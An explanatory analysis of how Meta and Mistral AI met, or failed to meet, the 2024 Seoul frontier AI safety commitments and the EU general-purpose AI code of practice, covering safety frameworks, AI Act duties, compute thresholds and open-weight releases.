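# How Meta and Mistral responded to the Seoul AI safety commitments and the EU code for general-purpose AI

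## The two companies and the two sets of commitments

Meta, the American owner of Facebook and Instagram, and Mistral AI, a Paris start-up, build large AI models and have let the public download many of them. In May 2024, both signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments at a summit in Seoul, promising to publish a document explaining how they would handle severe risks from their most advanced models. Only Meta published one. In July 2025, the European Union released a voluntary code of practice for companies that make general-purpose AI, which Mistral signed and Meta refused to sign.

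A year later, Meta had published a framework but still had not signed the EU code, while Mistral had signed the code but still had not published a framework. These findings come from the *AI Safety Index* (2026), in which the nonprofit Future of Life Institute graded nine AI companies on evidence up to 3 June 2026. A week after the Seoul deadline for publishing frameworks, The Midas Project (2025), a group that tracks AI companies' promises, had counted both Meta and Mistral among the signatories that had not met every part of their Seoul commitments.

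### Meta, Mistral and open weights

In 2024 Meta's models were called Llama. Nick Clegg, then the company's president of global affairs, pointed to Llama 3, its newest "open source" model, in the Seoul announcement. By mid-2026 Meta's flagship model, which the Future of Life Institute assessed, was called Muse Spark. In October 2026 Mistral published charts comparing its own model with open rivals, including a version of Meta's model called Muse Spark Open.

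Mistral is much younger and smaller than Meta. Arthur Mensch, formerly of Google DeepMind, founded it in April 2023 with Guillaume Lample and Timothée Lacroix, both formerly of Meta (Nolan, 2026, *Mistral says its new model, Large 4, is the best open model*). It released its first open model, Mistral 7B, later that year and has released others since. Its latest, Mistral Large 4, has a trillion parameters and was trained on a computing cluster that a Mistral executive described as a fraction of the size of its competitors'. Large 4 is close to the best open models at coding but trails the leading American models. On Terminal-Bench 4.0, a test of coding agents, it scored 41%, while Anthropic's Mythos 5.1 scored 60.9%.

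A model's weights, or parameters, are the numbers that training adjusts until the model performs well. Anyone with the file of weights and enough hardware can run the model. Most of the leading American developers keep the file on their own servers and sell access over the internet, which lets them watch for misuse, ban a customer, change the model or switch it off. Nolan writes that in June 2026 a US export-control directive forced Anthropic to suspend two of its models for nearly three weeks, and customers lost access to them.

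A developer that releases open weights gives up that control. Anyone can download the model, run it on a private machine and modify it, and further training can remove the developer's built-in refusals. Companies often call such models open source, as Clegg did, though the training data usually stays private. The release also cannot be undone, because copies sit on machines the developer cannot reach. Pierre Stock, Mistral's vice president of science, presents this as a selling point, since nobody can cut a bank or a hospital off from a model it already holds. It is also a safety problem. If a researcher finds a month after release that a model gives real help with a weapon, the developer can publish a safer version, but the old one stays in circulation.

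So the most important checks have to happen before the weights are released. Mistral released Large 4 in stages. It offered the model through its own servers on 6 October 2026, had security firms, vetted partners and state authorities probe it for weaknesses, and put the weights online on 29 October. Before that date, it could still have decided to withhold them.

### The Seoul commitments

The Seoul commitments are eight numbered undertakings that the governments of the United Kingdom and South Korea, joint hosts of the summit, secured from 16 companies. The UK government's *Historic first as companies spanning North America, Asia, Europe and Middle East* (2024) lists all 16, including Meta, Mistral, Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, OpenAI, Zhipu.ai from China and G42 from the United Arab Emirates. 01.AI, Magic, MiniMax and Nvidia joined later. AGORA, a public archive of AI policy documents,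 has the full text under the title *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024). In the text, the companies call the commitments voluntary and undertake to show that they have met them by publishing "a safety framework focused on severe risks" before the next summit, in France.

The British announcement quotes representatives of 13 of the 16 companies, all except Mistral, Naver and Samsung. Clegg, speaking for Meta, mentioned Llama 3, new safety tools for developers and his hope for more streamlined international initiatives, but not frameworks or thresholds. A press quotation is weak evidence of what a company intends, and the lack of one is even weaker evidence. Yoshua Bengio, the computer scientist who led the international scientific report on AI safety, welcomed the commitments in the same document and added that regulation would obviously have to accompany them.

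### What a safety framework is

A safety framework is a document in which a company sets out how it will assess severe risks from its models, what level of risk it will not accept, and what it will do if a model reaches that level. METR, a research nonprofit that tests AI models for dangerous abilities, introduced the idea in 2023, and the first company tried it that September. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) compares the 12 frameworks that companies had published by December 2025 and finds that the same components recur.

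A company begins with a threat model, a plausible route from its AI system to a catastrophe. The most common ones involve biological weapons, cyberattacks and the automation of AI research. The company then sets a threshold on that route. One of Anthropic's thresholds is the point at which a model can significantly help people with a basic technical education to make and use chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. The company tests the model, usually before release and at intervals during training, and tries to draw out everything it can do, because a weak test makes a model look safer than it is. If the results approach the threshold, the company adds safeguards, such as stronger security around the weights or limits on what the model will do and for whom. If the safeguards fall short, it holds back the release or stops development. Most frameworks also specify who inside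 the company oversees this process and how the document may change.

Some of these parts offer less protection than they appear to when a company publishes its model's weights. Securing the weights against theft is pointless once anyone can download them, and limits on who may use the model end at the same time. The main safeguard left is the decision whether to release the weights at all.

Safety frameworks vary greatly in strength. METR found that nine of the 12 frameworks set thresholds based on a model's capabilities, and eight set conditions for halting development. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) points out that lawmakers have begun to rely on these frameworks despite their differences. California's Senate Bill 53 requires large developers to write, publish and comply with a framework, and safety frameworks are also part of the EU code that Mistral signed.

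### The EU code

The EU code is based on the AI Act, a law that regulates companies offering general-purpose models in Europe. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, describes two tiers of obligations. A model that took more than 10^23 arithmetic operations to train counts as general-purpose, and its provider must meet transparency duties and respect EU copyright law. Above 10^25 operations, the Act presumes that the model poses a systemic risk, and the provider must also ensure that it is safe and secure. OpenAI's GPT-4, released in 2023, already exceeds the higher threshold. The Act requires providers of the most advanced models to assess and mitigate systemic risks, but does not specify what that means in practice.

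The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice is meant to fill the gap. Thirteen independent experts drafted it with input from more than 1,000 stakeholders, including model providers, academics and rightsholders, according to the European Commission's *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice now available* (2025). The Commission, the EU's executive, appointed the chairs who led the work. Of the code's three chapters, those on transparency and copyright apply to every provider of a general-purpose model. The third, on safety and security, applies only to the few providers whose models carry systemic risk, so whether it covers a company depends largely on whether the company's models exceed the 10^25 threshold.

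About 26 companies were among the first to sign the EU code, Kroet (2025) reported for Euronews. *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (European Commission, 2025) lists Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral and OpenAI among the signatories, but not Meta. A company can also sign only part of the code. xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, signed the safety chapter but not the other two.

Meta's duties come from the Act and apply whether or not it signs the code. Signing gives a company an agreed way to show that it complies, with less paperwork and more legal certainty. The European Commission also said in *AI Office invites providers to sign the GPAI Code of Practice* (2025) that, for signatories, it would focus its enforcement on whether they follow the code. A company that doesn't sign has to demonstrate compliance another way. The AI Office, which is part of the Commission, supervises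 both signatories and non-signatories.

(There is a second EU code with a similar name, on marking AI-generated content. The European Commission lists both Meta and Mistral among the companies that have committed to that one.)

### Timeline

- **May 2024.** On the 21st, the opening day of the Seoul summit, 16 companies including Meta and Mistral sign the commitments.
- **February 2025.** The Paris summit, and with it the deadline for safety frameworks, falls on the 10th and 11th. Meta has published its Frontier AI Framework and Mistral has published nothing of the kind. A few days earlier, on the 7th, the British government had added late signatories to its official page for the commitments.
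- **July 2025.** The Commission publishes the EU code on the 10th. Meta announces that it will not sign. In the same month, on the 14th, it brings out version 1.1 of its own framework, a date given by the Future of Life Institute (2025).
- **August 2025.** On the 1st the Commission names the first signatories, Mistral among them. On the 2nd the AI Act's duties for general-purpose models begin to apply.
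- **August 2026.** From the 2nd the Commission can enforce those duties. It can demand documents, run its own evaluations of a model and request corrective measures, as Martino Lena (2026), in *How the EU AI Office Can See the Choices*, explains.

From August 2025 to August 2026, Meta and Mistral both had legal duties that the AI Office could not yet enforce. They have until August 2027 to bring models that were already on the market in August 2025 into compliance.

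### Three senses of "binding"

Whether the Seoul commitments or the EU code bound Meta and Mistral depends on the meaning of "bound", which people use in at least three senses.

"Binding" sometimes means that an authority can punish a breach. A parking rule is binding in this sense because a driver who leaves a car on the wrong side of the street gets a fine, even if she never agreed to the rule or noticed the sign.

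Sometimes they mean that a rule is worded exactly enough for an outsider to tell when someone has broken it. "Be home by eleven" is such a rule, because a child who gets home at ten past has clearly broken it. "Don't stay out too late" leaves room for an argument at any hour, however strict the parent is.

People also sometimes call a promise binding because it changes what a person does. A man who tells his colleagues he is giving up cigarettes, and does so because he would be ashamed to be seen smoking, is bound in this sense even though nobody can fine him. If he had already lost the taste for cigarettes, the promise changed nothing, but his colleagues would see the same behavior. This sense is therefore the hardest to test. Meta might have written a safety framework without making the Seoul commitments, and Mistral might have met its duties under the AI Act in much the same way without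 signing the code.

The Seoul commitments and the EU code are both voluntary, but a voluntary commitment can still be enforceable once made, as a mortgage is. How far either one bound Meta or Mistral depends on whether anyone could punish a breach, whether anyone could recognise one, and whether the company acted differently because it had signed. A rule can be binding in one of these senses and not in the others. A curfew can set an exact time even if no parent enforces it, and many drivers pay a parking fine and park in the same place the next day.

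## What the two texts require

Two of the three senses of "binding" depend on wording, so a close reading can largely settle whether each text is binding in those senses. The Seoul commitments are about a thousand words long. The EU code's safety chapter is many times longer and is backed by a law that carries fines.

### The Seoul commitments, clause by clause

The only promise with a deadline, to publish a safety framework by the French summit, is in the opening paragraph of the text that AGORA archives, before the numbered clauses. The British hosts treated this as a plain promise to publish. The UK government's *New commitment to deepen work on severe AI risks* (2024), released the day after the signing, says that leading developers without a framework would now publish one before the summit. The companies also affirmed eight existing good practices without deadlines, such as attacking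 their own models to find weaknesses and reporting publicly what the models can and cannot do.

Under Clause I, companies will assess the risks of their frontier models throughout development, including before release, and should consider the results of outside evaluators "as appropriate". The phrase recurs in later clauses, and each time it gives companies discretion.

Under clause II, each company sets thresholds at which a model's severe risks would be intolerable unless the company reduces them. It should explain how it chose the thresholds and give specific examples of intolerable situations. According to a closing note, it should also be possible to assess whether a model has crossed a threshold. A framework that only committed a company to act "if the risks become too great" would fail this clause. The clause does not fix the level of the thresholds, however. A company could set a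 clear, checkable threshold that it never expects its models to reach, such as designing a new pathogen with no human help.

Clause III covers safeguards, including security for unreleased weights. Clause IV covers what happens at the threshold and contains the document's strongest pledge, that a company will not develop or deploy a model at all if safeguards cannot keep the risks below the threshold. This is the most important clause for a company that releases its weights publicly, because it cannot take them back.

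But the company that makes the pledge also sets the threshold, runs the tests and judges whether its safeguards are good enough. Under the pledge's wording, companies go ahead only if "they assess" that the remaining risk stays below the threshold. An outsider could hardly prove a breach without published or leaked results showing that a model had crossed the threshold before the company released it.

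Clauses V and VI commit companies to keep improving their methods, to follow their own frameworks and to give staff the responsibility and resources to do so.

In Clause VII, companies promise to be open about how they carry out the first six clauses, unless openness would increase risk or would reveal sensitive commercial information to a degree out of proportion to the public benefit. They should still share what they withhold from the public with trusted actors, including their home governments, again "as appropriate". A company's home government is that of the country where it has its headquarters, so Mistral could in principle have shown its plans only to French officials. However, the exceptions seem to cover only the details, because the promise to publish a framework is in the opening paragraph, which has no exception for secrecy.

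Clause VIII commits companies to explain "how, if at all" governments, academics and the public take part in assessing the risks and the framework. A company could satisfy it by stating that no outsiders take part.

Because the science is still developing, the text also lets companies change their approaches to the eight clauses, provided they publicly explain why. A company that explains itself can therefore drop a threshold without breaking its commitment. This permission probably doesn't cover a missing framework, because the promise to publish one isn't among the eight clauses, and a company that publishes nothing hasn't given any reasons either.

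### The definition of "frontier AI"

The Seoul commitments apply only to frontier AI, which the signatories define as highly capable general-purpose models that "match or exceed the capabilities present in the most advanced models". The definition includes no compute figure or list of models. It also leaves unclear whether "the most advanced models" means those of May 2024 or the most advanced at any given time.

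On a strict reading, only a handful of companies have a frontier model at any given time. Mistral's Large 4 trails the leading American models, so Mistral could defend its failure to publish a framework by arguing that it has no frontier model and the requirement does not apply.

A wider reading fits the text better. Clause II includes monitoring how close a model is to a threshold, which a company has to start doing before its models are dangerous. The opening paragraph also names Mistral among the organisations that undertake to publish, without requiring that a company first reach the frontier. It would be odd for a company to join a list of frontier developers and promise a document by a certain date if the promise did not apply to it. Still, the strict reading is possible, and nobody has the authority to reject it.

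Under the Seoul text, no court, regulator or panel receives the frameworks, no one is responsible for ruling on whether a company kept its word, and there is no penalty for breaking it. Computer Weekly asked the British technology department at the time when it would push for mandatory commitments and whether voluntary ones were enough. The department's reply, reported in *AI Seoul Summit 16 AI firms make voluntary safety commitments* (2024), began that the agreements "speak for themselves". There was some reason to ask, since four large developers had agreed at the previous summit to open their systems to testing before release, and Politico had reported that three of them had yet to give the British testers that access.

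### The AI Act's two layers of duties

The European Commission explains in its answers to common questions that the AI Act applies to any company that places a general-purpose model on the EU market, wherever the company is established. Meta's duties therefore don't depend on where it is headquartered.

Every provider has four basic duties under *Article 53*, in the European Commission's consolidated text:

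- keep technical documentation on the model, including how the provider trained and tested it, and hand it to the AI Office or national authorities on request;
- give information to businesses that want to build the model into their own products;
- have a policy for complying with EU copyright law;
- publish a summary of the content used for training.

A provider of a systemic-risk model has four further duties under *Article 55*, which the Future of Life Institute reproduces. It must evaluate the model with state-of-the-art methods, including adversarial testing. It must assess and reduce systemic risks, from development to use. It must track serious incidents and report them to the AI Office without undue delay. It must also protect the model and the hardware it runs on with adequate cybersecurity.

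Article 55 requires a company to manage systemic risks and be able to show that it does. It doesn't require the company to write a safety framework, set a threshold or publish anything about those risks. The EU code adds the requirement to write a framework.

*Article 51*, also in the European Commission's text, determines which models carry the further duties. A model belongs in the systemic-risk class if it has "high impact capabilities". *Recital 111*, one of the Act's introductory notes (hosted by the law firm Mishcon de Reya), defines these as capabilities that match or exceed those recorded in the most advanced general-purpose models, which is almost word for word the Seoul definition of frontier AI.

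The two texts differ in who decides whether a model qualifies. The Act presumes that any model above 10^25 operations does, and a developer that considers its model too weak to qualify has to persuade the Commission. The Commission can also classify a model below that threshold, on its own initiative or after an alert from a panel of scientists, and can take into account the number of users and the tools the model can operate.

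The 10^25 threshold may have become too low for its purpose. The independent experts who chaired the drafting of the safety chapter wrote it on the assumption that only about 5 to 15 companies would have systemic-risk duties. In an accompanying statement, which appears in the Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter*, they warned that hundreds of models might pass the threshold within a few years. They urged the Commission to update it and to give companies a quick way to contest the presumption. The Act allows the Commission to change the number, but the consolidated text of July 2026 still has 10^25.

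### Counting the operations

Anyone who knows two numbers about a model can estimate whether it passes the line:

operations ≈ 6 × active parameters × training tokens

A token is a word or a piece of one. During training, processing a token takes about two operations for each parameter in use, a multiplication and an addition. Working out how to adjust the parameters then takes about four more, for a total of about six operations per parameter for each token.

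The word "active" matters because many large models use only a fraction of their parameters on any one token. Suppose a model has a trillion parameters, as Mistral Large 4 does, and 49 billion of them are active. Training then takes 6 × 49 billion, or about 294 billion, operations per token, so the model reaches the threshold of 10^25 operations after about 34 trillion tokens. If all trillion parameters were active, it would reach the threshold in fewer than 2 trillion tokens.

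Meta's Llama 3.1 405B, released in July 2024, uses all of its 405 billion parameters on every token. Meta trained it on about 15.6 trillion tokens, so the formula gives 6 × 405 billion × 15.6 trillion, or roughly 3.8 × 10^25 operations, nearly four times the threshold. It passed the threshold of 10^25 after about 4 trillion tokens. The 49-billion model has more parameters in total, but it would need more than twice as much training text as Llama 3.1 405B to reach the threshold.

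This is a rule of thumb, and Article 51 counts the cumulative computation used for training. Later stages, such as the practice on coding and mathematics problems that now follows the main training run, can add substantially to the total. Outsiders also need the token count, so they can't complete the calculation if a company keeps that number private. For a model near the threshold, the result determines whether the whole safety chapter applies.

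### The open-source exemption

Article 53 exempts open-source developers from two of the four basic duties: keeping technical documentation for the authorities and preparing information for businesses that build on the model. They still need a copyright policy and a public summary of the training content.

To qualify for the exemption, a developer must release the model under a licence that lets people access, use, modify and distribute it, and must publish the weights along with information about the model's architecture and use. A company that publishes its weights but restricts what people may do with the model could therefore fall outside the exemption, even if it calls the model open source.

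The open-source exemption also doesn't cover systemic-risk models, and none of the Article 55 duties has an open-source exception. The reason can be inferred from the duties. A business that can download and inspect a model has less need of documentation from the developer, so openness partly replaces the two duties that the exemption removes. It doesn't similarly reduce the risk that somebody uses the model to build a weapon. Openness may help researchers find the danger sooner, but it also makes the model available to people whom the developer can't refuse.

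The 10^25 threshold matters for Meta and Mistral because the developer of an open model has very few duties below it, but above it has the same duties as the developer of a closed model, except perhaps for some of those on cybersecurity.

### Fines and dates

Under Article 101 of the EU AI Act, the Commission can fine a provider up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The 3% limit is higher when turnover exceeds €500 million. A company with sales of €100 billion could be fined up to €3 billion.

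The Commission can fine a company that, intentionally or through negligence, breaches the Act, gives misleading answers, ignores a request for documents, refuses access to a model for evaluation, or fails to carry out a measure the Commission has requested. The Commission first shows the company its preliminary findings and gives it a chance to respond. The EU's Court of Justice can cancel, reduce or increase the fine.

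Breaking the EU code is not one of these grounds. The code matters only when the Commission sets the amount of the fine, because it must take into account the commitments a company made in a code of practice. Presumably keeping them lowers the fine, though the article does not specify whether commitments should raise or lower it.

Enforcement began a year after the duties because of one exception in the Act's timetable. The chapters on general-purpose models and penalties applied from 2 August 2025 "with the exception of Article 101", as Springlex's *Article 113 Entry into force and application* (2024) shows, so the power to fine did not apply until the Act's general date of 2 August 2026. The Commission's other powers over models, which began the same day, extend to recalls, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Overview of the Code of Practice*, though a recall can do little about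 weights that people have already downloaded.

The August 2027 deadline for older models covers Llama 3.1 405B, but nothing that Meta has brought out since August 2025.

### What the Digital Omnibus changed

In July 2026 the EU amended the AI Act through a law called the Digital Omnibus. The law gave high-risk AI systems, such as those used in hiring or built into regulated products, until December 2027 or August 2028 to comply. It did not postpone the rules for general-purpose AI models.

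The Future of Life Institute's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) lists all the amendments to the EU AI Act, and none changes Articles 51, 53, 55 or 101 or the dates on which they apply. The law firm Steptoe also states in *EU AI Act amendments enter into force* (2026) that the amending law does not suspend or defer the duties for general-purpose models.

One amendment concerns the codes of practice, but it doesn't change what signatories have to do. Under the new Article 56(6), the Commission assesses whether a code covers the duties in Articles 53 and 55, taking "utmost account" of the AI Board's opinion, and publishes the result. The Commission and the Board had already endorsed the general-purpose code as adequate.

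The Omnibus also makes the AI Office the only authority for most AI products that a company builds on its own general-purpose model, and for AI inside the largest online platforms. In these cases, its officials can enter business premises, copy records and question staff. These powers cover finished products, while the rules above cover the underlying models, but companies like Meta and Mistral make both. Another amendment entitles the AI Office to "adequate resources", whereas the drafters of the safety chapter had asked for 100 people in its AI safety unit.

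### The code's safety chapter

Article 55 requires providers to assess and reduce systemic risks. *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models Safety and Security Chapter* (Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, 2025) turns this requirement into ten commitments, each with detailed measures. The central commitment is to have a safety framework, and the requirements for its contents are more demanding than those in the Seoul commitments.

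For each systemic risk, a signatory to the EU code defines tiers based on what a model can do. The tiers must be measurable, and at least one must be a tier the current model has not reached. The signatory describes the safeguards each tier would require and estimates when it will have a model that reaches the next one. Signatories must address four risks: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; loss of human control over a model; large-scale cyberattacks; and the manipulation of large populations or powerful decision-makers. Under the Seoul text, each company chooses its own list of severe risks.

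The chapter has its own version of the Seoul pledge to stop. A signatory may go ahead with a model only if it determines that the risks are acceptable, with a safety margin for errors in its tests and for safeguards that people find ways around. If the risks aren't acceptable, it must hold back, restrict, withdraw or recall the model as necessary, and it must add safeguards and assess the risks again. As in Seoul, the company decides whether the risks are acceptable, but the code requires it to give a regulator a detailed written justification, and the regulator can ask for the evidence.

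That justification goes into the Model Report, together with the test results, at least five random samples of the model's inputs and outputs from each relevant test, and any available reports from outside evaluators. The samples let the AI Office see what the model did, which it could not learn from a score alone.

| Document | When it is due | Who receives it |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Safety framework | Approved within four weeks of notifying the Commission about the model, and at least two weeks before launch | AI Office, unredacted, within five business days of approval |
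| Model Report | By launch, or up to 15 business days later if the AI Office accepts that the company is acting in good faith and has an interim report | AI Office, with redactions only where national security law requires them |
| Updated Model Report | At least every six months for the company's most capable models, with some exceptions | AI Office |
| First report on a serious incident | Between two and 15 days after the company learns of its model's involvement, depending on the harm | AI Office and, where applicable, national authorities |
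| Summary of the framework and Model Report | No date; only "if and insofar as necessary" to assess or reduce systemic risks | The public |

Small and mid-sized companies may put less detail in their Model Reports, but they still have to produce them.

Several of the code's measures apply directly to open weights. Safeguards must withstand attempts to remove them through further training, taking into account how the company distributes the model. One suggested safeguard is to withhold the weights at first and widen access in stages, which is roughly what Mistral did with Large 4. The security commitment ends once the weights are public. It doesn't apply to a model less capable than some open model already available, so a developer whose models trail the best open ones has no obligation to guard its weights.

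### Can a signatory comply without publishing a framework?

The EU code's safety and security chapter requires a company whose model poses systemic risk to have a safety framework and to give the AI Office a complete copy. The company must publish a summary of the framework only if doing so is necessary to assess or reduce systemic risks, and it may remove sensitive commercial information and anything that would weaken its safeguards.

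A company need not publish a summary of its framework if all its models count as "similarly safe or safer" compared with a reference model that meets the code's safety criteria. A signatory with no systemic-risk model has no obligations under the safety chapter.

If publication were always necessary, the drafters would have had no reason to make it conditional on necessity, or to add exemptions. This counts against the argument that publication is nearly always necessary because outside researchers can't find the flaws in a threshold they have never seen. The chapter's introduction gives that argument some support by telling readers to interpret the measures in light of the aim of reducing systemic risk. The company first judges what is necessary, and the AI Office can disagree.

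Mistral's lack of a public framework is therefore not evidence that it has broken the EU code. Mistral may have filed a full framework in Brussels, have no model that requires one, or have a duty it hasn't met, and outsiders can't tell which. But the Seoul promise was to publish a framework, so sharing one only with a regulator would not fulfil it.

### What signing changes

Meta and Mistral would have the same duties under the Act for the same model. Signing the code changes only how a company proves that it has met them. Meta, which did not sign, must demonstrate "alternative adequate means of compliance", and the Commission assesses whether they are adequate. Meta does not have to give the Commission a Model Report in the code's format or a framework with the code's tiers. Its dispute with the code is partly about whether those requirements go beyond the Act.

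A signatory could keep every commitment in the code and still, in principle, be in breach of the Act. The opening of the safety chapter states that following the code is not "conclusive evidence of compliance". Some accounts make signing sound safer, including CSET's, which describes it as bringing a "presumption of conformity", meaning that regulators will assume a company that follows the code complies with the Act. Articles 53 and 55 give that presumption only to companies that follow a harmonised standard, a formal European technical standard, and allow companies to rely on codes until such a standard exists.

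Signatories have a say in how the code works in practice. According to the European Commission, they have set up a task force, chaired by the AI Office, to apply it consistently.

The Commission cannot fine a signatory just because it stops following the code. The company can no longer use the code to show that it complies with the Act, though, and has to show this by other means, as Meta, which did not sign, must from the start. If it can't, the Commission can fine it for breaking the Act.

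| Sense of "binding" | Seoul commitments | EU code |
| --- | --- | --- |
| An authority can punish a breach | No. Nobody rules on breaches, and there is no penalty. | Only through the AI Act. Since August 2026 the Commission can fine a company whose failure to follow the code also breaches the Act. |
| The text is precise enough to identify a breach | Yes for publishing a framework by February 2025, unless the company denies that it has frontier AI. Mostly no for thresholds and the pledge to stop, because each company sets and judges its own. | Yes for deadlines and required contents, though mainly the AI Office can check them. Less so for whether a risk is "acceptable" or publication "necessary". |

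## Who published a safety framework by the Paris summit

Meta published its framework on 3 February 2025, a week before the summit opened. AGORA's *Meta Frontier AI Framework (Version 1.1)* (2025) gives this date, but the Future of Life Institute dates version 1.1 to July, so AGORA presumably filed the later text under the first version's date. In its newsroom, Meta (2025) described the framework as a guide to its decisions about releasing models, "in line with the commitment we made" at Seoul.

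The Center for AI Policy, in *Meta's Frontier AI Framework*, commended Meta for keeping its commitments but found "concerning omissions and ambiguities" in the company's framework. It also pointed out that Meta had not acted entirely at its own discretion, since it had already promised in Seoul to set thresholds and be open about them. The Midas Project was stricter, concluding that Meta had not met every part of its commitments. The two assessments are compatible, because a company can publish on time and still leave out things that the commitments call for.

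### Twelve of 20 signatories

METR keeps a list of what the 20 signatories have published, *Frontier AI Safety Policies*. It sorts them as follows.

| What the company published | Signatories |
| --- | --- |
| A safety framework (12) | Amazon, Anthropic, Cohere, G42, Google DeepMind, Magic, Meta, Microsoft, Naver, Nvidia, OpenAI, xAI |
| A document of another kind (2) | IBM, Samsung |
| No framework (6) | 01.AI, Inflection AI, MiniMax, Mistral, Technology Innovation Institute, Zhipu AI |

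IBM summarised the AI governance practices it already had, and Samsung wrote about AI that runs on its devices. METR counts neither document as a framework for severe risks, but both companies did respond to the Seoul commitments in writing. That leaves Mistral among the six signatories, out of 20, that published no response.

Nine of the 11 American signatories published a framework, but none of the three Chinese ones did. One of South Korea's two signatories published, as did one of the United Arab Emirates' two and Canada's only signatory, Cohere. Mistral was the only signatory from the European Union, the one place that was about to write safety duties for these models into law.

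It is harder to tell how many of the 12 were on time. METR had all 12 on its list in March 2025, so none was more than about seven weeks late. METR had already compared the frameworks from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind in August 2024, so those three were early. For some of the others, the names of the files that METR links to suggest a date. Cohere's includes "february-2025". Amazon's includes "2-7" and "2-9", which look like 7 and 9 February, just before the summit. xAI's gives 20 February, nine days after the summit closed.

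The xAI file, which may be a revision of an earlier document, was a draft. It described thresholds and procedures that "could be used" to make the company's models safer. The version that the Future of Life Institute assessed in 2026 dates from August 2025. So at most 12 of the 20 signatories met the deadline, or at most 11 if a draft doesn't count.

The number of frameworks stopped rising after March 2025, and METR still counted 12 that December. Companies that had missed the deadline apparently felt little need to catch up.

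### Mistral since the deadline

Mistral still had no public framework in June 2026, sixteen months after the summit. The Future of Life Institute gave its graders a table comparing the companies' frameworks. It filled Mistral's column with the wording of the Seoul commitments and noted that these were "just for reference" because Mistral had signed them but published no framework of its own.

The institute also sent all nine companies a questionnaire about their safety practices. Five replied, and Mistral did not. Like Mistral, Zhipu (now called Z.ai) had signed at Seoul and had no framework, but it answered the questionnaire, and its chief executive signed a public call to prohibit the development of superintelligence until scientists broadly agree that it can be done safely. The institute found no information on whether Mistral would tell a government about a serious incident or whether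 it shares warnings about threats with other developers.

As of 6 December 2026, no framework from Mistral had come to light, and neither had any explanation of why there wasn't one.

Mistral has published other documents about safety and conduct, but none is a safety framework of the kind promised at Seoul. Its *Usage Policy* sets rules for customers, on the principle that technology should be "as neutral as possible". The policy does not cover the company's open-source models or products that customers run on their own hardware, where Mistral has least control after release. *Child abuse prevention* commits the company to building safeguards against child sexual abuse into how it develops, deploys and maintains its models. This is a voluntary safety pledge, broadly like Seoul's but about a different harm, so Mistral has no objection in principle to publishing such pledges. Mistral also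 has a code of conduct that sets out its values and the standards it expects of its suppliers, according to its *Do you have a Code of Conduct?*.

When Mistral released the weights of its latest model in October 2026, it reported how often the model refuses malicious requests about hacking. That result is useful, but a safety framework would have set in advance the refusal rate below which Mistral would withhold the model.

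### What Arthur Mensch says about severe risk

Mistral has given no official explanation. The closest substitute is its chief executive Arthur Mensch's interviews, in which he has been consistently sceptical of extreme risks from AI. In 2024 he told the investor Elad Gil that the discussion of existential risk was "ill defined and has little scientific evidence", including the idea that language models could help somebody make a biological weapon. In April of that year, a month before the Seoul summit, Business Insider quoted him comparing talk of artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do whatever a human mind can, to creating God. He said that, as a strong atheist, he didn't believe in it.

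In February 2026 he told Le Monde that warnings about extreme risks were often "distraction tactics". He argued that large companies exaggerate the danger to win regulation that locks out smaller competitors. The Future of Life Institute, which collected these statements, judged Mistral the most dismissive of frontier risk among the nine companies.

His latest remarks came on 29 September 2026, the day after OpenAI cancelled the release of a model that had failed the company's own safety standards. He told CNBC that the American safety debate had been "a cover for the negligence of some of our competitors" and that Mistral had no plans to slow down (Constantin, 2026, *'A cover for the negligence'*).

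It's tempting to conclude that Mistral wrote no framework because its chief executive thinks the risks are imaginary. There are two problems with this.

Mensch held these views before Mistral signed, so if they were a reason not to write the document, they were also a reason not to promise it. They also don't set Mistral apart from Meta, which published its framework even though senior figures there had expressed similar doubts. In 2024 Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, described deception by AI systems as a longer-term, theoretical risk and said that Meta focused more on the risks it could see today. Yann LeCun, then its chief AI scientist, was an even better-known sceptic, and Nick Clegg, who spoke for Meta at Seoul, had called the whole subject a "moral panic".

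Secondly, Mensch does take some large risks seriously. He told Le Monde that the biggest near-term risk is AI's influence on how people think and vote. In the CNBC interview he said that AI agents with access to many tools can "do things that you do not expect", and that companies need systems to contain them. The Seoul text lets each signatory decide which risks are severe, so Mistral could have written a framework that covered mass manipulation and agents that act unexpectedly, left out biological weapons, and still reasonably claimed to have kept its promise.

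Mensch's opinions make the missing framework less surprising, but they don't really explain it. A small company that saw no commercial benefit in publishing one and expected no penalty for skipping it would do the same, whatever its chief executive believed.

### Were Mistral's models "frontier" in early 2025?

Mistral's best defence is that, on a strict reading of "frontier AI", it had no frontier model in February 2025, so the promise never applied to it. The company does not appear to have made this argument in public, but it deserves consideration.

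It has some support from a source with no reason to favour Mistral. In July 2025 the chairs who drafted the EU code's safety chapter named examples of the most advanced models on the European market, in a statement hosted by artificialintelligenceact.eu. They chose OpenAI's o3, Anthropic's Claude 4 Opus and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro. These were only examples, but a reader in Brussels might have expected a European one if there had been an obvious candidate. (They didn't name a Meta model either.)

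Computing power would be a more objective test than the Seoul definition offers, but Mistral hasn't disclosed enough to apply it. Stanford CRFM's *Mistral Transparency Report* found that the company had not disclosed the computation, the hardware or the amount of data that went into Mistral Medium 3, a 2025 model. Outsiders therefore can't estimate how that model compared with its rivals in scale.

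Mistral, however, markets itself as a frontier developer. It gives its mission as "putting frontier AI in everyone's hands", lists "frontier models" among its products and writes of its "frontier lab roots". These descriptions weaken any claim that it isn't a frontier developer when a safety commitment falls due, although marketing departments use the word loosely and a slogan shouldn't be read as a legal admission.

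The actions of other signatories are stronger evidence. Magic, an American start-up that builds coding models, was further from the frontier than Mistral but still published a policy. According to METR, Magic named the dangers it was worried about, gave illustrative capability levels and promised to develop detailed tests before it deployed a frontier coding model. A company behind the leaders can honestly keep the Seoul promise this way, by saying what it will do when it catches up. METR has drafted an example, "AI Safety Framework for Pre-Frontier AI", for companies that want a starting point. Mistral could have written a short policy of this sort with little effort.

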